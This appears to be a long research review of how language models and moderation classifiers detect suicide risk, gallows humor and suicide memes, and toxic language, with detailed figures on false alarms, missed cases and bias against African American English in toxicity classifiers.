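A developer can give a prompted model an instruction about exaggeration. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, two opposite prompts. In the ultra-sensitive prompt, they told it to choose "suicide" whenever in doubt. In the conservative prompt, they told it to default to "non-suicide" and to discount teenage exaggeration without serious intent, among other things, but also to pay attention to indirect signs. They ran both prompts on posts from r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers, counting all r/teenagers posts as non-suicidal, and on 1,605 posts in which a language model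 had expressed suicidal thoughts only indirectly.

| GPT-5 prompt | r/SuicideWatch posts caught | r/teenagers posts flagged | Indirect posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-sensitive | almost 100% | about 82% | 99% |
| Conservative | 90% | about 15% | 56% |

The middle column is calculated from the published recall and F1, using the fact that the two forums contributed equal numbers of posts. A detector that flags four in five posts on a general forum for teenagers is useless, even if some of those writers were struggling. The conservative prompt removed most of these flags but missed almost half of the indirect posts.

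The tradeoff was much milder with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Under its own conservative prompt, it flagged about 7% of the r/teenagers posts and still caught 98% of the indirect ones. The effect of telling a model to discount exaggeration evidently depends on the model, so developers have to measure it again whenever they change models. The indirect posts were also long, averaging about 420 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they give a model far more information than a three-letter message does.

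Song and colleagues got their best results by combining methods. In one version, a language model answers separate questions about each difficult post, including whether its language is metaphorical and whether it expresses a credible intent. A second classifier then weighs the answers. This version caught 98% of the r/SuicideWatch posts and 99% of the indirect ones, with an F1 of 0.98 on the two forums. Because the questions are separate, a metaphor need not cancel a sign of intent elsewhere in the post, but the published scores do not show how much the metaphor question contributed.

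A stricter way to exclude exaggeration is to count only explicit statements. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labels chatbot conversations this way. It counts explicit present or future intent and deliberately excludes hints, as well as metaphors such as "I died laughing." This rule doesn't settle how to label "kms," because the phrase is explicit in form and only the situation shows whether the writer means it.

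Current chatbots still have trouble with hints of suicide risk. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and teenagers played by a language model, using scenarios written by clinicians. When a teenager showed indirect signs of suicide risk, the chatbots failed to respond adequately in 52% of cases. A prompt stating that the user was 13 to 17 and asking the chatbot to prioritize safety left that figure at 52%, although it cut failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. Clinicians checked a sample of the conversations for realism, but no teenagers did. The study scored harmful, missing and late responses, so it does not measure how often chatbots raise false alarms over harmless exaggeration.

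The chatbots had rarely overlooked the warning signs. Mock and colleagues used another model to examine the reasoning that some of the chatbots saved before replying. At the start of a conversation, this reasoning identified a warning sign as a safety concern 69% of the time, mentioned it without connecting it to any risk 30% of the time, and omitted it 1% of the time. After a full disclosure, the share identified as a concern rose to 89%. Sometimes the reasoning identified a risk but skipped or postponed a step that the clinicians' criteria required, almost always because the simulated teenager had already refused help.

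## Gallows humor and suicide memes

A teenager who types "kms" because a website is slow does not mean it literally. Gallows humor is joking about death or suffering, often by people close to it. It is harder to interpret because the joke may be about something true. A man with a bad heart who says he no longer buys green bananas may really doubt he will live to see them ripen.

Yoshimura, Bilbrey and colleagues (2024), in *Sanity through Insanity*, quote the sociologist Obrdlik, who in 1942 defined gallows humor as "humor which arises in connection with a precarious or dangerous situation." Obrdlik added that such humor bears the marks of the group that created it. The paper also draws on McGraw and Warren's theory that people laugh at a broken norm when the breach seems harmless to them, for example because they feel distant from it or the setting permits it. An ambulance crew may therefore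 laugh at a joke that would horrify the patient's family.

### Who jokes about death

Gallows humor is ordinary talk in some jobs. Mercer, Morgan and Lotto (2024), in *A qualitative exploration of the views of paramedics*, interviewed ten British paramedics, who said that joking about death got them through their shifts and brought crews together, but that people outside medicine would not find the jokes funny. Nurses and nursing assistants described similar humor among colleagues in *Facing the unknown COVID-19 pandemic*, a study in three European countries. Soldiers and veterans joke this way too, though researchers have studied their humor less.

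Newcomers have to learn to take the jokes. In *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, a digital forensics technician recalled being quite offended by a colleague's joke and only later recognizing such jokes as a way of coping. Crime scene investigators sometimes use dark jokes to identify who belongs, according to research that Yoshimura and colleagues review. These workplaces are small speech communities, and an engineer who labels training data is an outsider to most of them.

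People with depression also joke about their condition, often in memes, which are captioned images that users copy and adapt. Akram, Drabble and colleagues (2020), in *Exploratory study on the role of emotion regulation*, showed 16 memes about depression and 16 about everyday life to 43 people with marked depressive symptoms and 56 with few or none. The group with marked symptoms found the depressive memes funnier than the other group did (3.8 against 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5) and was more willing to share them (3.2 against 2.0). Both groups found the everyday memes about equally funny.

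### Coping or disclosure

Some researchers see jokes about suicide as a way of coping, because laughing at a hardship can make it feel smaller and help people in the same position feel less alone. Others see them as disguised disclosures, because a joke lets someone mention a suicidal thought and still say "only kidding" if the listener reacts badly.

Much of the evidence that suicide memes help people cope comes from people's own accounts. In *What Do You Meme?*, Chen, Robinson and Conway (2025) sorted 6,823 comments from r/SuicideMeme, a Reddit forum for jokes about suicide, by topic. Many commenters thanked the poster, laughed, or said that the meme described their own life. A smaller number said that a meme had upset them or was too close to their own experience. But people who find such memes distressing are unlikely to join the forum, so the comments skew positive.

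Studies that measured well-being are less encouraging. Yoshimura and colleagues surveyed 93 American veterans and expected those who used more dark humor to feel closer to other veterans and more satisfied with life. But humor was unrelated to closeness, and veterans who made more jokes at their own expense were less satisfied (a correlation of −0.41). The survey could not show whether the jokes lowered satisfaction or less satisfied veterans made more of them. It also used a general questionnaire about humor styles, since no specific measure of dark humor exists, so its results may have little bearing on jokes about death.

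Other results are mixed. Yoshimura and colleagues cite one study where humor seemed to protect firefighters from burnout and traumatic stress, and another where child exploitation investigators who joked about victims had more work-related stress. Lancaster and Phillips (*How does the use of humour in the UK ambulance service*, 2021) found only four studies on the British ambulance service that met their criteria.

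In the study by Akram and colleagues, people with symptoms rated depressive memes 2.8 out of 5 for their power to cheer up a depressed person, compared with 3.2 for everyday memes. Akil, Ujhelyi and Logemann (2022) found that seeing depression memes increased depressive mood (*Exposure to Depression Memes on Social Media Increases Depressive Mood*).

Humor style is linked to suicidal thoughts, which is part of the evidence that joking can be a form of disclosure. *Do humour styles moderate the association between hopelessness and suicide ideation?* (Drake and Sears, 2023) surveyed 424 adults recruited online and 168 university students. People who joked more at their own expense reported more suicidal thoughts, with correlations of 0.37 among the adults and 0.39 among the students. These correlations account for about 15% of the variation in suicidal thoughts between people, so many who joke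 this way have no such thoughts. The link may also differ in the general population, because about 60% of the online sample was recruited by asking for people with recent thoughts of self-harm.

Drake and Sears also measured self-enhancing humor, the habit of cheering oneself up with a joke. They expected it to protect people, but among the online adults it had no correlation with suicidal thoughts (−0.01). Among the most hopeless, those who used it more had more suicidal thoughts. A detector should therefore not treat a cheerful joke about a bad situation as a sign of safety.

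Finding suicide memes funny is a poor warning sign too. Govorov, Solondaev and Ivanova (2025), in *Perception of depressive and suicide memes with different types of punchlines*, divided 520 people into groups at higher and lower suicide risk, using their answers about depression, past suicide attempts, social ties and other factors. The higher-risk group found memes about the idea of depression or suicide funnier than any other kind in the survey, but its average rating was 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 7, close to the lower-risk group's 2.82. The groups differed more on ordinary memes, which the higher-risk group rated 2.45 and the lower-risk group 3.09. To use this pattern, a detector would need to compare a person's reaction to dark jokes with their reaction to other jokes.

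This result seems to conflict with the large difference that Akram and colleagues found, but the two teams studied different people. Govorov and colleagues recruited mainly through online communities that joke about mental illness and suicide, where even people at low risk probably enjoy such humor. Akram and colleagues recruited students and the general public, and compared only the people with the most and the fewest symptoms.

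Some jokes plainly refer to the writer's own experience. In *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok*, Grant-Allen, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 188 popular videos and found that some creators used gallows humor and sarcasm to refer to self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The researchers did not try to separate self-harm with suicidal intent from self-harm without it, because they saw no reliable way to infer intent from a post unless the creator stated it.

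Someone who jokes about wanting to die may be both coping and disclosing a real wish to die, so a detector that identifies the joke as coping still cannot determine whether the person is at risk. That depends on what the person is coping with. A paramedic may be coping with the deaths of patients, while a member of r/SuicideMeme may be coping with suicidal thoughts.

### Moderation systems on 1,049 suicide memes

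*FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) tested how software handles such jokes, using 1,049 memes posted on r/SuicideMeme between 2018 and 2022. Annotators graded each meme on a scale adapted from the C-SSRS, with levels for no suicidal severity, a wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts, planning, attempts and death. They also marked metaphors, puns and irony. At least one of these appeared in 903 memes, and irony or sarcasm appeared in 833.

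For most of the memes, one annotator from psychology and one from computing worked independently, and a third person settled their disagreements. Kappa was 0.65 for severity and 0.56 for figurative language. The first two annotators chose the same severity level for only 72% of the memes, even though they had trained on the scale and could take their time, so no detector's score against the final labels can be very exact.

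Chen and colleagues then ran three moderation systems on the memes: Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation tool. The table gives the share of memes at each level that each system flagged for suicide or self-harm.

| Severity of the meme | Memes | Azure | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| Wish to be dead | 189 | 27% | 31% | 24% |
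| Suicidal thoughts | 339 | 62% | 39% | 48% |
| Planning | 163 | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| Attempts | 167 | 66% | 43% | 58% |
| Death | 30 | 63% | 33% | 50% |

All three systems flagged between 14% and 30% of the memes in which annotators saw no suicidal severity and missed between 44% and 50% of the memes about planning suicide. Azure flagged memes that expressed a wish to be dead slightly less often than memes that expressed nothing suicidal. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

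The flags were also a weak indicator of severity. Azure was only about 1.8 times as likely to flag a meme about planning suicide as one with no suicidal severity, and OpenAI's tool was about 3.5 times as likely. OpenAI's tool was clearly better than Llama Guard on this forum, since it raised half as many false alarms and caught more of the memes about suicidal thoughts and attempts.

These errors are misreadings of a meme's content, and not necessarily of the poster's state of mind. A meme can depict suicide without expressing a wish to die, and someone who posts a harmless-looking meme may be in danger. Chen and colleagues assumed that a meme expressed its poster's own feelings unless it indicated otherwise, and they state that the labels are not clinical judgments.

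Figurative language may explain some of the missed cases. Azure also gives each item a self-harm score from 0 to 7, and among memes of equal severity it tended to score the figurative ones lower than the literal ones. The literal group was small, though, with only 146 memes spread over six severity levels.

Language models had similar trouble. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since replaced, graded severity best, with an average F1 of 0.72 on 208 test memes when given a few worked examples. The published breakdown covers 55 memes, evidently its errors, and the model rated 32 of them too low. It underrated 29 of the 48 ironic memes in this group and 3 of the 7 others, but with so few non-ironic memes, the difference could be due to chance. The model also tended to overrate mild memes and underrate severe ones. Part of that pattern is unavoidable, because the model cannot rate a meme below the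 bottom of the scale or above the top.

Chen and colleagues found that the model underrated the severity of figurative memes even when the figure of speech had been correctly identified. In one case, annotators judged that an ironic metaphor indicated planning, but the model detected only suicidal thoughts. Telling the model to look for irony would not be enough to correct such an error, because it would still have to assess how serious the thought behind the irony was.

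Dark humor is difficult to recognize from words alone. In *When Jokes Cross the Line*, Johns, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) gave five language models transcripts of 1,211 short YouTube videos. The models matched human annotators' labels of regular or dark humor only 46% to 50% of the time. The transcripts, like typed messages to a chatbot, lacked the speaker's face, timing and tone of voice. Newer models may do better.

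### What a single forum leaves out

Every FigSIM meme came from a forum devoted to jokes about suicide, and 85% expressed at least a wish to be dead. The memes without suicidal severity probably share much of the others' imagery and vocabulary. Ordinary jokes from elsewhere should be easier for a detector to dismiss, so the false positive rates of 14% to 30% are likely far higher than they would be in general conversation. The rates of missed cases may also not apply to chatbots, because a meme's meaning depends on both picture and caption, while a chat message usually has only words.

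The forum also contains few jokes of the kind that medical staff make about the deaths they see at work. Annotators marked only 21 of the 1,049 memes as describing someone other than the author, so FigSIM provides almost no evidence about how detectors treat people who make such jokes.

An earlier classifier had the opposite weakness in its data. Chen, Robinson and Conway trained it to separate memes on r/SuicideMeme from memes on r/memes, a general humor forum, which it did with about 80% accuracy. Suicide memes it missed, typically because they were metaphorical, made up 65% of its errors. But the rules of r/memes forbid any mention of suicide, so the classifier had hardly any harmless jokes about suicide to learn from, and its accuracy does not show whether it could tell such jokes from sincere memes about suicide.

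### Two jokes

Suppose a nurse finishes a night shift and types, "If one more patient dies this week, I'm climbing into the morgue for a nap," and someone else writes, "Lost my job today. On the bright side, I can stop saving for retirement."

A keyword list that includes "dies" or "morgue" would flag the nurse and miss the second writer, who uses no words about death. A trained classifier could make the same errors if it had learned to associate death with danger and "on the bright side" with good spirits.

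Distinguishing hyperbole from gallows humor helps in interpreting the nurse's message. The nap in the morgue is an exaggeration, but patients have died and the nurse is exhausted. Nothing in the message suggests a wish to die, so it would probably count as no suicidal thinking on the C-SSRS.

The second joke could mean that the writer can no longer afford to save for retirement, or that they don't expect to live long enough to need the savings. Even a perfect irony detector could not tell which, because the sentence fits both readings equally well. Earlier messages might help, especially if they showed hopelessness, which had a correlation of 0.54 with suicidal thoughts among the students that Drake and Sears surveyed. Asking the writer directly might settle it.

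The nurse could also be in distress. The paramedics in the interviews linked long reliance on dark humor to emotional detachment, and Mercer and colleagues suggest that crews could watch for heavier use of it as an early sign of burnout or mental illness, though they have not tested this. If they are right, a morgue joke from a nurse who has made them for years means little, but a sudden increase, or a shift from jokes about the ward to jokes about not waking up, would be a reason to check on the nurse.

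## Dialect bias in toxicity classifiers

Outsiders can misread a dialect. The best-documented case in software involves African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. Its grammar makes some distinctions that General American English lacks. For example, "He be working" means that he works regularly. The evidence comes from toxicity classifiers, which score text for rudeness, abuse or hate, and it may not apply to distress detectors.

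Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective, a toxicity tool from Google's parent company, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. However, speakers of African American English understand both sentences as harmless.

### How researchers identify the dialect

To compare error rates, researchers need thousands of tweets in each dialect, but Twitter users rarely state their race. Most studies therefore rely on a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. They matched geotagged tweets with census figures for the surrounding blocks. The model learned which words were typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents, and it estimates how much of a new tweet's language fits each group. Researchers usually count a tweet as African American English (AAE)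 if the estimate for the Black group is at least 80%.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber report in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) that tweets with high AAE estimates contain vocabulary, grammar and phonetic spellings that linguists associate with AAE. But the estimate is a poor guide to the writer's race. When Sap and colleagues applied the model to tweets by people who had reported their race, the AAE estimate had a correlation of only 0.21 with being Black. Many Black Americans don't use AAE in every tweet, or at all, and some people outside the community imitate it online.

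The model identifies AAE by its words, some of which a toxicity classifier may have learned to treat as abusive. Tweets with those words would then be more likely both to count as AAE and to be flagged, which would exaggerate the link between AAE and flagging. Studies that use self-reported race avoid this problem, but they measure the effect on Black authors as a group, not on AAE itself.

### More false alarms and fewer missed cases

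Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. The first, here called the Hatebase dataset, was built by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. Crowdworkers then labeled about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, the Founta dataset, has about 100,000 tweets and combines random tweets with negative ones that contained listed terms. Crowdworkers labeled each tweet hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

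| Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase: wrongly flagged as offensive | 46% | 9% |
| Founta: wrongly flagged as abusive | 26% | 4.5% |
| Hatebase: hateful or offensive but passed as harmless | 1% | 8% |
| Founta: hateful, abusive or spam but passed as harmless | 4% | 31% |

The classifiers raised about five times as many false alarms on AAE tweets as on white-aligned ones, but they missed much less of the AAE content that annotators had labeled as a problem. The Hatebase classifier still labeled 94% of AAE tweets correctly, compared with 88% of white-aligned ones, so anyone who checked only overall accuracy would have concluded that it favored AAE.

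The 46% figure is the most quoted of these and probably the least certain. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, divided the Hatebase dataset in the same way and found that the test portion had only 49 AAE tweets that annotators had not labeled toxic. The Founta figures come from a larger dataset with more harmless AAE tweets and show a gap of similar proportions.

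Sap and colleagues then ran the classifiers on millions of ordinary tweets. On average, the Hatebase classifier put the probability that a tweet was offensive at 39% for AAE tweets and 19% for white-aligned tweets. For authors who had reported their race, the averages were 20% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. Nobody had labeled these tweets for offensiveness, so interpreting the gaps as bias requires assuming that both groups write offensive tweets at the same rate.

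Perspective's toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.45 with African American English (AAE) in the Founta dataset but only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. Most tweets in any dialect are bland, so average scores differ little between dialects. A small correlation can still mean a large difference in how often tweets in each dialect are flagged, because few tweets score above the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the problem was limited to one or two datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets and ran the classifiers on tweets by people who wrote mostly in African American English (AAE) or mostly in white-aligned English. The table shows the share of each group's tweets that received the label.

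| Who labeled the training tweets | Label | AAE authors | White-aligned authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and antiracist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| US crowdworkers (Hatebase) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| A research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers (Founta) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

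The racism labels were the only exceptions. One classifier applied that label slightly less often to AAE authors, another applied it equally often, and both used it on well under 1% of tweets. A classifier trained on the activists' labels still flagged AAE authors twice as often for sexism, although the activists might have been expected to label more fairly than crowdworkers.

These rates include every flagged tweet, and some of those tweets may have been abusive. Sap and colleagues measured false positives, which are closer to what most people mean by an unfair error. According to *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language software, papers about AAE use "racial bias" to mean different things, so their ratios cannot be compared directly.

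### Swear words or grammar

Better handling of profanity would fix most of the extra flags on African American English (AAE) if swear words cause them, but if the dialect's grammar is the cause, AAE speakers who never swear would be flagged too.

Davidson and colleagues began to separate the effects of dialect and word choice by comparing only tweets that contained a particular word. One was the form of the n-word ending in "-a," which many Black Americans use without hostility. It appeared in 2.25% of tweets by African American English (AAE) authors and 0.15% of tweets by white-aligned authors. The other, "bitch," appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. The Hatebase and Founta classifiers gave nearly every tweet with either word some kind of abusive label, regardless of the author's group, but dialect still influenced how severe the label was. Among tweets with "bitch," the Founta classifier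 labeled 7.4% of those by AAE authors as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of those by white-aligned authors.

Together, the two words appear in about 3.3 percentage points more of the tweets by AAE authors. The gap in hateful, offensive or abusive labels was about 14 points for the Hatebase classifier and 15 for the Founta classifier, so the two words account for at most a quarter of it. Sap and colleagues also tested whether any single word explained the correlations between AAE and each toxic label, by removing all tweets that contained a given word and recalculating. Almost all the correlations remained, whichever word they removed.

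In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on the Hatebase and Founta datasets and applied them to 50,000 tweets in African American English. They then replaced each swear word in about 6,000 tweets with a milder word of similar meaning and ran the classifiers again. The share of these tweets that the Hatebase classifier labeled offensive fell from 96% to 64%. The share that the Founta classifier labeled abusive fell from 68% to 51%, and the share it labeled hate speech fell from 28% to 5%.

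Swearing clearly has a large effect, but even the reworded tweets were flagged more than twice as often as AAE tweets in general. Some replacements were still rude, such as "butt" for "ass." In a check of 50 reworded tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated this part of the work and broadly confirmed the result, but the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacements.

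Harris and colleagues did not reword any white-aligned tweets. Milder words would presumably reduce flags on those tweets too, so the experiment shows that swearing makes AAE tweets more likely to be flagged, but not how much of the gap between the dialects is due to swearing.

One study tested the effect of grammar by searching 50,000 tweets that a dialect model had rated as at least 90% African American English (AAE). The search covered four kinds of feature: auxiliary verbs such as "finna" (about to), markers such as the habitual "be," words such as "ain't" before a verb, and double negatives. The Hatebase classifier labeled between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each category offensive, compared with 28% overall, though only 138 tweets had double negatives. These results show that AAE tweets with these features are labeled offensive about as often as other AAE tweets. They don't show whether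 the same thoughts in General American English would be labeled offensive less often.

Other evidence suggests that swearing doesn't fully explain the bias. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) ran six toxicity and sentiment tools on tweets, YouTube movie reviews and transcripts of two sets of interviews. They counted each text's expressions from a dictionary of AAE and controlled for grammar and for LIWC's word categories. Most of the tools still gave worse scores to texts with more AAE expressions, especially in the online texts. In one pair of sentences without swear words, Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24, and another tool, Detoxify, scored them at 0.03 and 0.76.

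Resende and colleagues may not have fully controlled for swearing. Harris and colleagues found that the swearing category in a 2007 version of LIWC lacked many swear words common in African American English. If the version that Resende and colleagues used has the same gap, some of the apparent effect of dialect could be an effect of swearing.

The division between swearing and grammar is also partly artificial. In AAE, "his ass" can work much like a pronoun, which linguists describe as a grammatical construction. Harris and colleagues mention this construction but treat "ass" as a swear word in their rewording. On the available evidence, most of the bias in toxicity classifiers comes from words, including swear words, reclaimed slurs and unfamiliar spellings, and nobody has shown that grammar adds much. A speaker of AAE who rarely swears is probably less likely to be falsely flagged than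 one who swears often, but more likely than someone who writes in General American English.

### From outsiders' labels to higher scores

The bias begins when researchers collect tweets, before anyone labels them. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), reports that abusive posts make up no more than about 3% of Twitter. A random sample would contain mostly harmless tweets, so researchers search for words they associate with abuse. Davidson and colleagues explain that some terms in the Hatebase list are common in African American English (AAE) and appear more often on Twitter than the rest of the list. Searching with the list therefore collected a disproportionate number of AAE tweets, most of which contained those terms.

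Annotators judge each tweet without knowing who wrote it or to whom. In the Hatebase dataset, Xia and colleagues found that 97% of the African American English tweets in the test portion had a toxic label, compared with 83% of tweets in the whole dataset. In the Founta dataset, the figures were 71% and 32%.

Sap and colleagues tested whether the annotators' ignorance of dialect contributed to these labels. They showed 1,351 tweets to crowdworkers, about three-quarters of whom were white, and collected five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, a second was also told the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers to each question for AAE tweets.

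| Information given | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Information about dialect reduced the first kind of rating by about a fifth, and information about race reduced it by more than a quarter. Only information about race had a statistically reliable effect on ratings of personal offense.

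The experiment doesn't show that annotators only needed a reminder, because the instructions in both informed conditions also said that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples. Some workers may have changed their answers because the instructions implied what the answer should be, or because they did not want to seem prejudiced. Even so, the drop suggests that a substantial minority of the "offensive" labels on AAE depend on what the annotator knows about the speaker. Sabadin and colleagues describe a later study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. If that finding holds, some labels reflect attitudes that information about dialect may not change.

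A classifier that flagged every AAE tweet in the Hatebase dataset would agree with the annotators 97% of the time. Training rewards this agreement, so the classifier can learn to treat any word typical of AAE as evidence of toxicity, even if nobody would call the word offensive. A harmless tweet with several of these words can then cross the threshold for being flagged as toxic.

A classifier can learn to associate African American English (AAE) with toxicity even if its annotators are not prejudiced. It would do so if every label were correct but the keyword search had found mostly abusive AAE tweets and few harmless ones.

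### Attempts to remove the bias

Xia and colleagues tried to train a toxicity classifier to ignore dialect. Their system has three parts: an encoder that converts a tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier that uses those numbers to predict toxicity, and a second classifier, the adversary, that uses them to predict whether the tweet is AAE. The adversary first learns to recognize the dialect. The encoder then learns to produce numbers that help the toxicity classifier but push the adversary's predictions toward 50%. These two steps alternate for ten rounds. The encoder's training error weights toxicity prediction at 5% and confusing the adversary at 95%.

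On the Founta dataset, Xia and colleagues' method reduced false positives for offensive language in African American English (AAE) from 20.9% to 17.7%, while accuracy fell by about one point. On the Hatebase dataset, false positives rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues attribute this increase to the dataset's labels: 97% of its AAE tweets were labeled toxic, so there were almost no harmless ones on which the method could show an improvement.

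The encoder always retained some information about dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 points, and further training also made the toxicity classifier much worse. The same words indicated both dialect and toxicity in the data, so removing information about one also removed some information about the other.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several other methods on the Founta dataset. In one, they trained the main classifier alongside a small model whose only input was the dialect estimate. The small model accounted for whatever dialect alone could predict, which was meant to make the main classifier rely on other evidence. They discarded the small model after training. In another, they kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a classifier, on the theory that superficial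 cues make examples easy.

They also tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3, an early language model, rewrite AAE tweets labeled toxic in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84% on average.

| Method | False positives on AAE tweets | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
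|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Dialect-only helper model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The helper model had almost no effect. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives on AAE, but it lowered the share of tweets flagged by about one point for both Black and white authors, so the gap hardly changed. Changing the labels worked best. It removed about a quarter of the false positives and a third of the gap between Black and white authors, even though the rewriting was crude. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the rewriting method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and could itself produce toxic text. They recommend having AAE speakers label the data.

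The automatic methods achieved so little partly because they assume the labels are correct and only try to stop the classifier from relying on dialect. If annotators labeled a harmless AAE tweet toxic, a classifier trained to ignore dialect will learn to associate the label with other words in the tweet. Faulty labels in the test data also make the results hard to judge, because correctly passing such a tweet counts as an error.

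Reducing the classifier's reliance on swear words also made it less accurate overall. The uncorrected classifier flagged 65% of tweets that contained swear words but that annotators had labeled harmless, much worse than the near-perfect handling of harmless profanity in HateCheck's simple sentences. A helper model that used only swear words reduced that rate to 44%, but overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%.

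A later toxicity model promoted as fair was only a partial improvement. Resende and colleagues tested a version of Detoxify called "Unbiased", which scored "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.53. That was lower than the ordinary version's 0.76 but still far above the 0.02 that "Unbiased" gave the conventional spelling.

### Tests of newer language models

Language models learn from far more text than these classifiers did, but they still respond differently to AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. It paired 17,479 real AAE tweets with General American English versions written by another model, then had each of the six label both versions positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the two labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs.

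Some of the differences could come from rewriting that changed the meaning. Three native speakers of AAE checked 2,000 examples for whether the meaning matched, and all three gave the same judgment on 91% of them. Faulty rewriting explained little of the inconsistency in one model, Gemma 3, whose labels agreed for 85% of all pairs and for 87% of a subset chosen to exclude such errors. These results show that a change of dialect can change the label, but they do not show whether the AAE version usually got the more negative label, so they do not establish that AAE produces more false alarms.

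The same project found that grammar affected how models chose to continue a text. Models tended to choose General American English even after an AAE opening, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this tendency most strongly. Harris and colleagues found no such effect on toxicity labels, but the two results do not conflict because labeling toxicity and choosing a continuation are different tasks.

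The researchers reduced the preference by changing the models' internal states as they ran. They measured the average difference between the internal states for AAE and General American versions of a sentence, then added a multiple of that difference at the four layers that most influenced the preference. This shifted the models toward matching the user's dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included changing the prompt and further training. The experiment measured continuations, so the researchers didn't test whether the method would also make toxicity labels fairer.

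Sabadin and colleagues, who all have ties to the safety company Tuteliq, compared five open moderation systems in eleven languages. The study did not cover dialects of English, so it cannot show whether current guard models still flag AAE too often, but it does show how differently one system can treat different speech communities. The table gives the share of harmless sentences the system flagged, followed by the share of hate without slurs or swearing that it missed.

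| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

Judged only by false positives, four of the five systems treated Hindi speakers at least as well as everyone else. The word list flagged no Hindi sentences, harmless or hateful, because its entries were in a different script from the test sentences. The three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed more hate. A low false positive rate can mean that a system classifies a community's speech accurately or that it rarely flags that speech at all, and only the missed cases show which is true.

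PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language. It also missed hate in Arabic at almost three times the rate of any other language except Hindi.

Much of the problem with the toxicity classifier was that it used the same threshold, 0.5, for French and Portuguese. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. It flagged 42% of harmless French sentences and 58% of harmless Portuguese ones, and missed 54% of hateful French sentences and 25% of hateful Portuguese ones. Separate thresholds would make the error rates in the two languages more similar, but would not make the classifier better at telling hate from harmless speech in either.

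Sabadin and colleagues measured how well systems tell hateful sentences from harmless ones, using the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The larger version of Qwen3Guard averaged 81% across nine languages, up from 65% for the small version, but the gaps between languages widened. The score rose only from 55% to 59% in Arabic and stayed at 54% in Hindi. Native speakers did reliably better than the software in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, so the sentences were possible to judge.

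Test sentences written from templates are simpler than real posts, so the exact rates may not apply to them. Comparisons between many groups also exaggerate inequality when the samples are small. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 sentences in each would still show an average gap of 9 percentage points between the best and the worst.

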